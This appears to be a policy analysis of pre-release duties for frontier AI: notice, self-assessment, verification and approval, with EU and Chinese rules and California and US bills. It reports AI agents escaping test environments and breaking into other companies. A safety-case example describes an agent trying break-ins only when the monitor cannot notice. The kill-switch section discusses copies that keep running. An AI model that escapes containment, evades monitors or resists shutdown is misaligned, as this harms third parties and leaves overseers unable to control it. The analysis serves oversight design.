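Another danger falls outside frontier developers' reports. According to Matias and Zhang, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Legislators could act before an attacker builds such a worm if they accept a laboratory demonstration as evidence. Requiring observed harm would mean waiting for an attack, and a rule on future releases won't remove the models that people have already downloaded.

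## Forms that a duty before release can take

A legislature that wants to regulate AI models before release has to choose what kind of duty to impose. Before a developer starts selling a new coding agent, for example, the law could require the developer to notify a government agency and wait, do its own check of the product against a written standard, have an outside assessor evaluate it, or get the agency's approval.

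### Four designs compared

| Design | What the developer submits | Who reviews it | How long it takes | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification with a waiting period | A description of the model and whatever test results the law requires | Agency staff, if they choose to | A fixed wait, such as 30 or 90 days | The agency has to object in time, or the release goes ahead |
| Self-assessment against a standard | A signed declaration, with the test records kept on file | The developer | As long as the developer's own tests take | The developer must fix the model first; the agency can punish a false declaration later |
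| Independent verification | The model, its test records and the developer's safety claims | An assessor the developer does not control | Weeks or months, depending on access | Depends on the law: a critical report, a required repair or a blocked release |
| Approval | A full application, often with a safety case | The agency, sometimes with outside experts | Until the agency decides | The model stays off the market |

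Notification is the cheapest design and the quickest to set up, because nobody has to agree on a test first. But a developer can send an almost empty notice, as most US chemical makers did under the original TSCA. An AI law could list the test results that every notice must include and start the review period only when the notice is complete. It could also let the agency pause the review period while it waits for answers. If the agency did that often, developers would in practice be waiting for permission.

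Self-assessment suits companies that release often, because they don't have to wait for a regulator to review each release. It works for US car makers partly because the regulator buys cars and tests them. An AI regulator could do this even more cheaply by opening an ordinary customer account and running the standard tests. It would have to hide who owned the account, since a developer could give inspectors a safer version of the model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them.

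Independent verification is less reliable when the developer chooses and pays the assessor, because the developer will tend to pick a lenient one. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. There may be too few AI assessors to assign at random, but a regulator could still choose the assessor and charge the developer a fee.

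Approval gives the agency the most control, but developers can't release a model until the agency's staff have assessed it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before it gained the power to demand access to frontier models. If an agency of that size formed six teams and each assessment took a team eight weeks, it could finish about 39 assessments a year. That would be more than enough if eight developers each released two models a year. If they each submitted six major updates a year instead, the backlog would grow by about nine assessments a year.

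A lack of money is part of the problem. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $4 billion that Amazon invested in Anthropic, and warn that strict rules without funding can be counterproductive. Fees from developers could pay for more reviewers, as they did at the FDA, but an agency can't hire quickly when there are too few experts. Both shortages are a good reason to require approval only for a few models and use lighter duties for the rest.

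Verification and approval also favour large companies. A $2 million assessment adds 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to that of a $10 million one, and a large company can earn money from its older models while it waits. Gailmard and colleagues note that companies may lobby for regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Exempting small developers would remove their disadvantage but let some dangerous models through. Having the government pay for their assessments would be safer.

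### A phased path from notice to approval

Belfield gives the fullest account of how a government could move from requiring notice to requiring approval. The plan covers four subjects, and the duties for each become stricter as models become more capable.

| Subject | First duty | Later duty | Possible final duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Notify the government before a large run | Submit a risk assessment before the run | Obtain approval for the run |
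| Security | Describe the protections for the model's weights | Meet stricter written requirements | Seek help from intelligence agencies against attacks by other states |
| Data centres | Report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs | Give auditors anonymised usage reports | Admit inspectors |
| Release | Share the company's own test results | Let independent bodies test the model | Obtain authorisation to release it |

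The risk assessment before a training run would describe the abilities the developer expects, the likely risks, the security arrangements and the testing plans. Independent assessors would comment on it. Belfield compares the final stage to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments. If a model failed its tests at the release stage, the developer could train it further or strengthen its safeguards, then try again.

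Auditors could look for secret training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. Auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Governments could also require companies to accept oversight before acquiring a large number of advanced chips.

A big advantage of checking a model before training is that staff can't yet use it and thieves can't yet steal it. A regulator could judge the company's security fairly well at that stage, but with no model to test, it would have to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. Belfield therefore wants testing during training as well as afterwards.

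Belfield argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little cost, because companies already plan large runs carefully and assess their risks. This is a good answer to concerns about the cost of a notice or a report, but requiring approval can also cause delay. Chips that cost $10 billion and last four years lose almost $7 million of their value each day, so leaving them idle for 30 days would waste about $200 million. The company could usually avoid most of that loss by applying early or using the chips for other work.

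The plan's main gap is that it has no test for when to move from one stage to the next. Belfield says only that duties could tighten as capabilities and risks grow. A legislature could write such a test into law as a trigger clause. Belfield accepts that the plan becomes less attractive if developers can use better algorithms to build powerful models with much less computing power, or can spread training across many sites.

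### What a safety case would contain

A developer applying for approval might have to submit a safety case. For the coding agent, it would need to cover at least these points:

1. The exact version of the agent, who may use it and which tools it can reach.
2. The main claim, such as a limit on how often the agent breaks into outside computers.
3. The ways in which the agent could cause serious harm.
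4. The argument that each of these risks is low enough, with the evidence.
5. The assumptions behind the argument and the best objections to it.
6. The events that would make the case invalid, such as a real break-in or a new tool.

For each kind of harm, the developer could argue that the agent can't cause it, that it doesn't tend to try, or that safeguards would stop it. Different evidence supports each argument. For example, poor results on hacking tests, even with good tools, would suggest that the agent can't break into computer systems.

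In an invented example, an agent attempted no break-ins in 3,000 independent test runs, so the developer can be 95% confident that it attempts one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. The monitor caught all 300 attempts that testers planted, so the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives fewer than one successful break-in per 100,000 runs, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. At a million runs a day, that still allows up to ten break-ins a day.

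The multiplication also assumes that the monitor catches real attempts as often as planted ones. If the agent tries only when it can tell that the monitor won't notice, the limit goes back to one in 1,000, or 1,000 break-ins a day. A reviewer who saw this argument would know what to ask for, such as more runs, planted attempts by a cleverer attacker or a version of the agent without internet access.

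A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A government-commissioned review found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that the independent adviser had failed to check their work properly. An AI regulator should therefore pay somebody to look for reasons each case might be wrong.

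### Checks before release in the EU

The EU uses self-assessment for most high-risk AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The provider of a recruitment tool doesn't need an authority's approval, but it has to manage the tool's risks, write technical documentation, set up a quality management system and check the tool against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration, registers the tool in an EU database and attaches the CE mark, as Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)* explains.

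Under the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), the provider of a biometric system may assess it itself only if it has applied the official standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise, a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has authorised to do assessments, must assess the system. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider can't legally sell the system. AI inside a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, goes through that product's existing approval process.

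None of this is compulsory yet, because the EU postponed the rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the rules were due to begin, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late standards and the slow creation of national assessment systems, which shows that a law can require assessments before there are enough assessors to do them.

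Many systems already on the market when the rules take effect won't have to meet them until their makers significantly change the design. Cuatrecasas notes that the amendment also clarified who benefits from this grace period. TSCA made a similar exception for existing chemicals, although software usually changes much sooner than chemicals.

Under separate rules for general-purpose models, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and protect the weights. It doesn't have to wait after notifying the Commission or get the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

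Signatories of the code of practice also promise to give the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The report explains how the developer assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable, so it resembles a safety case. The code also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic, but it means that when many companies need evaluators and there are too few, some models can be released without independent evaluation.

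Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it and fine its developer. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. For the most capable models, the EU therefore combines notification and self-assessment with a power to intervene later.

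European rules might also protect people elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that developers can avoid extending this protection by giving European customers full documentation and everyone else less, because the model is the same everywhere. Another argument is that the code's safety measures change the model itself, and a separate version for each market would be expensive. The second argument is stronger for training and built-in safeguards than for outside filters, which a company can easily switch on or off by country.

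### Checks before a public launch in China

China requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. The company also has to register the service by sending the provincial cyberspace office its assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and test the service, then send the file to the national office. A company that fails has to fix the problems before it can launch.

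The official term for this is closer to "filing" than "approval", but it works much like approval because the service can't launch without it. The 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision, and the process often takes months. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but officials rely on it when they review applications. The company must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer.

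| Test | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general risk questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. The main sample is also large enough for a fairly reliable result. A model that gives acceptable answers to 88% of the questions has at most about a 3% chance of reaching 90% by luck.

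Under China's standard, a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. The company also writes the questions, so it can make them easy or train the model on them, though testing by officials reduces this problem. The larger gap is that the standard mainly tests what a model says. Its 31 risks don't include an agent breaking out of a test environment or helping someone make a biological weapon. China's system is good evidence that a government can run numerical tests on hundreds of services before launch, but much weaker evidence that the same approach would work for catastrophic risks, for which there is no agreed set of questions.

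### Models that only the developer uses

OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face breach. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that this raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally.

Two exemptions in the AI Act could protect the developers. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service.

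Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, according to 黃 (2026) in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission also told Soares that the duties on advanced models last from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

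Other readings could bring internal use within the law. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four, one of which relies on the fact that "putting into service" includes a company's own use. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. According to a summary by SAIG, a website about the Act, the preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes that have no consequences for third parties, but a break-in at another company plainly has such consequences.

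Scannell's reading fits the words of Article 2(8) better if the model was still being tested and nobody was using it for ordinary work. The exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market or entered service, rather than on whom it harms. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accidental escape. The Commission would have a much stronger case if one of the models involved was already on sale in the EU, or if staff relied on it every day.

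*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. In a second round, the office asked how many incidents had happened, how many affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both had replied by late November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January.

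Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies, and it has not found either company in breach. The companies may object that the July break-ins came before the Commission could issue fines, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

Reporting is also disputed. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

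A new law could avoid these arguments by stating when the duty begins, such as the first time a model runs with access to tools or when staff start using it for daily work. Approving the test environment would be more practical than approving every experiment, which would badly slow research and require far too many reviewers. Governments take a similar approach to dangerous microbes, letting an approved laboratory run many experiments without asking permission for each one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests to Soares that regulators could restrict internet access until a developer fixes its safety problems. That would directly address the cause of the escapes and still let most research continue.

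### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, and they can't take the copies back. If a flaw in a hosted model enables one serious crime a week and the developer fixes it in three weeks, the flaw contributes to three crimes. If criminals use a published model with the same flaw for two years, at the same rate, it contributes to about 104.

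Qiao and colleagues want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences may be hard to reverse. They also want people to remain able to take over, roll back or shut down a system. Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of that control, so testing before release matters more. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for data, supply-chain and open-source governance.

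Published models also need different tests, because users can remove their refusals with a small amount of extra training. A high refusal rate therefore proves very little. The assessor should first try to remove the safeguards and then measure what the model can do. It should also try likely improvements, such as connecting the model to hacking tools, because other people will try them later.

The EU Act applies to developers even if they give a model away. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that "placing on the market" includes making a model available non-commercially. Free and open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw such a model from the EU, but that would do little about copies on people's own computers. China's measures regulate services to the public, so it is less clear that they cover weights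 posted for download.

There are good reasons not to ban open release. Outside researchers can study a published model closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. A strict approval rule could also leave the most capable models in the hands of a few large firms. If equally capable weights are already online, blocking another set prevents little extra harm. The strictest review should therefore apply to the first open model that would give the public a new dangerous ability.

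One compromise is to require a developer to offer such a model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. Users would find some of the flaws while the developer could still fix them. The hosted period would not show what people could do with the model after removing the safeguards, so the developer would still need the capability tests. A national rule also can't stop a developer in another country from publishing its own weights.

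### Models that change every week

Regulators have already had to deal with medical AI that changes after approval. Under a 2022 US law, a manufacturer can give the FDA a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The EU Act has a similar rule. Article 43 requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but if the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

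This works less well for frontier models, because a developer may not know in advance what an update will do. The plan could instead specify the tests and the acceptable scores. The developer could release an update immediately if its scores were acceptable, and would need a full review if they weren't.

Even a simple test of an update needs many runs. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that the share of runs in which an agent attempts a break-in has risen from 1% to 2%. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, it would need about 1,800 runs of each version. With daily updates, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring a second test to confirm each alarm would cut them to about one a year, but would lower the chance of detecting a real doubling from 80% to 64%.

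Only automatic tests are cheap enough to repeat this often, so human reviewers can concentrate on new models, failed tests and regular reassessments. The EU's code already asks signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A binding expiry date would go further by requiring developers to stop offering a model if they didn't renew its assessment.

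## The attempt to move from reporting to binding standards in the United States

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that required both a safety check before release and incident reporting, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, legislators got him to sign SB 53, which requires incident reporting but not the safety check. Since the summer of 2026, state officials have been trying to restore much of what that law left out. As of December 9, 2026, California has SB 53 and two newer laws on verifiers and auditors, none of which requires developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Stronger measures are still proposals, both in California and in Congress.

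### What California gave up in 2024 and 2025

SB 1047, the California Legislature's vetoed bill, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess risks before release, be able to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and show the attorney general the full audit report on request.

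The bill's reporting duty was broader than SB 53's. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, including a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The incident had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The Hugging Face breach would have fit that definition better than it fits SB 53's, although lawyers could still have argued about how much the risk had risen.

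Newsom wanted firmer evidence, and he also objected to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to cover. He thought a small specialised model could be just as dangerous as a large one, and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. This was a fair criticism of the threshold, but legislators could have answered it by covering more models instead of dropping the duties. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the bill also faced massive opposition from industry. Newsom maintains that the veto was "the right decision at the time".

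State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53. He based the new bill on the expert report Newsom had commissioned, and the bill initially went further than the final law. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version with yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans. Even that version only required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, while SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

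By September 2025, legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The California State Assembly says they made these changes "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The audits weren't due to begin until 2030, so removing them did not affect events in 2026. But limiting some incident categories to events that cause actual harm had a large effect, because it left California without a clear right to be told about the escapes.

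SB 53 provides for its own revision. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, the attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of the models and developers covered. Incident reports were supposed to lead to better rules through this process. Newsom ordered a review of the law more than three months before the first summary was due.

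### Two laws on verifiers and auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 allows the state to certify "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with enough technical skill to examine a model for safety risks and recommend repairs. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

AB 1405 predates the summer's incidents, since a state Senate committee heard the bill a year earlier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill as a way to enrol auditors and set minimum standards for audits that other state laws might require. A California State Assembly analysis of an early version of SB 813 pointed out that the state had considered several audit requirements and enacted none. That version would have created a commission to write safety standards. Under the final law, an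 existing department, the Government Operations Agency, certifies verifiers.

The two laws prepare assessors, but no law yet requires frontier developers to use them. Preparing assessors first is sensible, since the EU set its rules for high-risk systems first and had to postpone them, partly because the assessment bodies weren't ready. But the California agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verifier, and some of its other work under the new laws isn't due until December 1, 2027. If the legislature made verification compulsory early in 2027, developers would have nobody certified to do it.

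### The executive order and its four questions

The dates come from *Executive Order N-9-26*, which California Governor Newsom signed on September 18. As reasons, the order cites revelations that people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons, and that AI agents had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also mentions calls from within the industry for a slower pace and stricter rules.

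*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the weeks before the order. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and several other industry leaders had endorsed the call.

The order told the Government Operations Agency to report by November 16 on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

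1. Placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits and evaluations.
2. Having outsiders verify the safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file.
3. Requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier checking regularly that it works.
4. Widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of events in which a developer loses control of a model, such as those of the summer.

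The order binds state agencies and imposes no requirements on AI companies. Under the second question, private verification organisations determine which standards are adequate. As with the FRONTIER Act in Congress, they could then have ended up deciding how much risk the public has to accept.

A kill switch is harder to check than it sounds. If a developer runs a model on 10,000 servers and the switch stops 99.9% of them, ten copies are still running, and one may be enough to continue an attack that an agent has already started. The switch also would not stop a copy that someone has stolen or that the agent has placed on another company's computers. A useful test would measure how many copies keep running and how quickly the others stop, and the verifier would need to know where all the copies are.

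### The state report of November 2026

The agency's answer came out on November 18. It is 85 pages long, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies new forms of regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

The report goes well beyond the four questions. As the Governor of California summarises it, the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them write their own. Outsiders should test and verify models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and keep verified procedures for containing a model and shutting it down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

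The report also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The order's four questions did not mention this. Unlike the other rules, a cap would limit how developers use AI in their own research, whether or not they release the result.

The report's best change is to have the state, rather than the verifiers, set the standards, because elected officials have to answer for how much risk they allow. It is also the hardest part to carry out, because the state would need standards for every AI company, and CEN and CENELEC have spent more than three years on standards for specific uses. California could start with the security of test environments, where the incidents show what to prevent and an inspector could check whether a machine can reach the internet.

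Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him saying that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". All the reactions it reports are favourable, but the article draws on two releases from the governor's office, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition the plan will meet. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or act under his existing powers.

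A special session could have saved a lot of time. A law that California passes in a regular session normally takes effect the following January 1, so a 2027 law would take effect in January 2028. A law from a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. Legislators can speed up an ordinary bill by declaring it urgent, but that requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

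### AB 1 and SB 27

Legislators introduced 21 bills on AI on December 7, the first day of the new regular session, according to the Lost Coast Outpost story. They range from a moratorium on data centres to a bill that would classify certain AI agents as weapons of mass destruction. Two of the bills include most of the November report's ideas on frontier models. None of the bills can move forward until the legislature returns in January.

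Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would turn SB 53 into a law with safety requirements. The table compares the two, using her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and AI commentator Mowshowitz's reading of the bill, *RTFB* (2026).

| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Threshold of 10^25 operations |
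| Developers with the fullest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 50 | One |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Duty before release | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | Assess the model for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release |
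| Outside check | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers |
| Emergency power | None | The Office of Emergency Services can order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release |

AB 1 would require a developer to assess its model and deal with severe threats, but the developer could then go ahead without the state's permission. The emergency power is only for stopping a developer, so a developer with inconclusive tests could probably release its model unless the evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services found a reason to intervene.

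The evaluators may matter more than the formal assessment. An evaluator who works in the building can see the logs, not just the results the developer has prepared for an outsider who arrives a week before release. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs in May that the leaders handling a related problem in July had not heard about. An evaluator inside the company might have passed them on. Because the state assigns the evaluators, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. Evaluators could still become too friendly with the people they work beside every day, which is a good reason to rotate them.

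Covering internal use is just as important. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so a check that applied only at public release would not have covered that model.

AB 1 would cut the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 casualties to one, which almost any popular model might meet. If a model answers ten billion requests a year and one answer in a billion contributes to a death, the model contributes to about ten deaths a year. The change is much less drastic if AB 1, like SB 53, counts only harm that comes about in certain ways, such as through expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without human supervision. Mowshowitz reports that the bill also counts recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He strongly endorses AB 1, although he expects legislators to fix technical problems in it.

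Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, deals with the speed of development. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk reduction, research and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power a developer puts into frontier research, make it spend a minimum share on reducing risk, and make it wait before using new models to automate research.

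Escaped agents are weak evidence for these limits. Becker argues for them on the grounds that competition leaves companies too little time for safety work. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the press conference on the bill that companies were neglecting basic safety practices because they were afraid of falling behind. If that is right, a rule for every competitor could help where a promise by one company could not. But California can bind only developers within its jurisdiction, and a rival elsewhere could use the delay to catch up.

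The choice of measure is also difficult. If the state let developers use 40% of their chips for research, a developer with a million chips could use 400,000. If it bought another million, it could use 800,000, doubling its research without breaking the limit. A laboratory with 100,000 chips and no customers would have to rent out or switch off 60,000 of them. A percentage limit would therefore restrict a research start-up more than a large company with a busy chatbot. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz cites, thinks AB 1 seems good but has related doubts about SB 27's use of fractional limits on computing power.

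A fixed ceiling would avoid that problem, and Mowshowitz thinks the bill might also allow one. The state would then need to know what level is dangerous, which nobody can yet measure. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 only because he thinks RSI could be less than a year away. A year ago, he would not have endorsed it, because he would have worried too much that the state would apply such a law badly or too aggressively.

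Newsom, who leaves office in January, said in early December that he planned another executive order so that agencies could "hit the ground running" if the bills pass. The order would speed up administrative work, but it can't create the duties that the bills would impose.

### Federal proposals

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by overriding state law, which is called preemption. The main federal proposals differ on whether to do so.

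The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set up a federal framework and, for three years after passage, block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. As of December, nobody had formally introduced it. Newsweek notes that the draft might conflict with the testing rules and development limits in the new California bills. The word "specifically" may leave room for more general laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to adequately secure and monitor the models that hacked Hugging Face, and a suit under a law that applies to all businesses might survive even if AB 1 did not.

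Two other proposals would give the federal government power to stop a model. Senate negotiators drafted one, according to a Reuters report that Stan relays. Three House members outlined the other, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

| | Senate negotiators' draft | SAFE AI Act outline |
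|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government judges one of the most advanced models unsafe | A frontier model poses a "serious and immediate danger" |
| Tester | In dispute | An outside body checks the developer's work |
| Stop power | Blocking a release | Emergency authority to stop a model |
| Appeal | Federal court | Promises "due process" |
| Effect on state law | Overrides state AI laws | Leaves states free to adopt stronger protections |
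| Status | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September | Outline published, bill text still to come |

The Senate draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants any agreement to make developers work with government experts who verify and test their models. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, has described the talks as covering biological and nuclear threats. A final bill limited to those threats would leave out break-ins by AI agents, the danger with the strongest evidence.

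The right to appeal could determine how strong the government's power to block a release is. Suppose a court takes six months to hear a case about a model that will be out of date in a year. If the block stays in place during the case, the developer loses half of the model's commercial life, even if the court eventually rules in its favor. If the court suspends the block, the developer can sell a model for six months that may then be ruled dangerous. A law could reduce both problems by giving the court a deadline of a few weeks and letting a judge see confidential test results.

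The SAFE AI Act would work more slowly before an emergency, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. But it is the only one of these three proposals that would clearly let California go ahead in the meantime. One of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Utah Republican who wants her own state to be able to set safeguards too, so Democrats aren't the only ones who want to protect state laws.

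None of the three will pass soon. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so even the FRONTIER Act would have to start again. President Trump has called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", Kuang reports, and he could veto whatever Congress passes.

### Who wants binding rules and who objects

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules on September 9, nine days before Newsom's order. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the proposed requirements. Developers would have to follow common protocols for testing and independent assessment, monitor their models for misalignment, and give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. They would also have to put each model through an alignment evaluation, or "gate", before deployment.

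The notice requirement would have covered OpenAI's agents in July. The deployment gate probably wouldn't have, because OpenAI had not deployed the model that caused most of the damage. The gate is also much less burdensome for developers than AB 1's check before internal use, which could delay their research.

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states create similar rules that Congress can later adopt for the whole country. The company had supported four California bills, and Newsom had signed two of them the day before its request. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but now wants to toughen it.

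Stanciuc is suspicious of the request because a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and OpenAI has the resources to meet the requirements on its list. The coalition of consumer and campaign groups that wrote to the Senate in September had a similar worry. It wanted the government to set the standards because companies that write their own rules can choose ones that are easy for them to meet.

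Mowshowitz rejects this charge against AB 1 and SB 27. He argues that their meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off than their smaller rivals. He is right that a company rarely benefits from a rule that binds it and exempts its competitors. But AB 1 would cover more developers than SB 53 does, and a new company would take on the full duties as soon as it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research. The charge is also more plausible against a federal law that copied OpenAI's list and overrode AB 1, because OpenAI would then have exchanged a strict state law for a milder national one.

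Other support from the industry is hard to interpret. Microsoft has published a paper that calls for government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz also lists individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who like one or both of the California bills. One of them hoped Google would support the bills, which suggests it had not yet done so. Employees' online posts don't commit their employers, and the companies' lobbyists may ask for something quite different once legislators begin to amend the bills.

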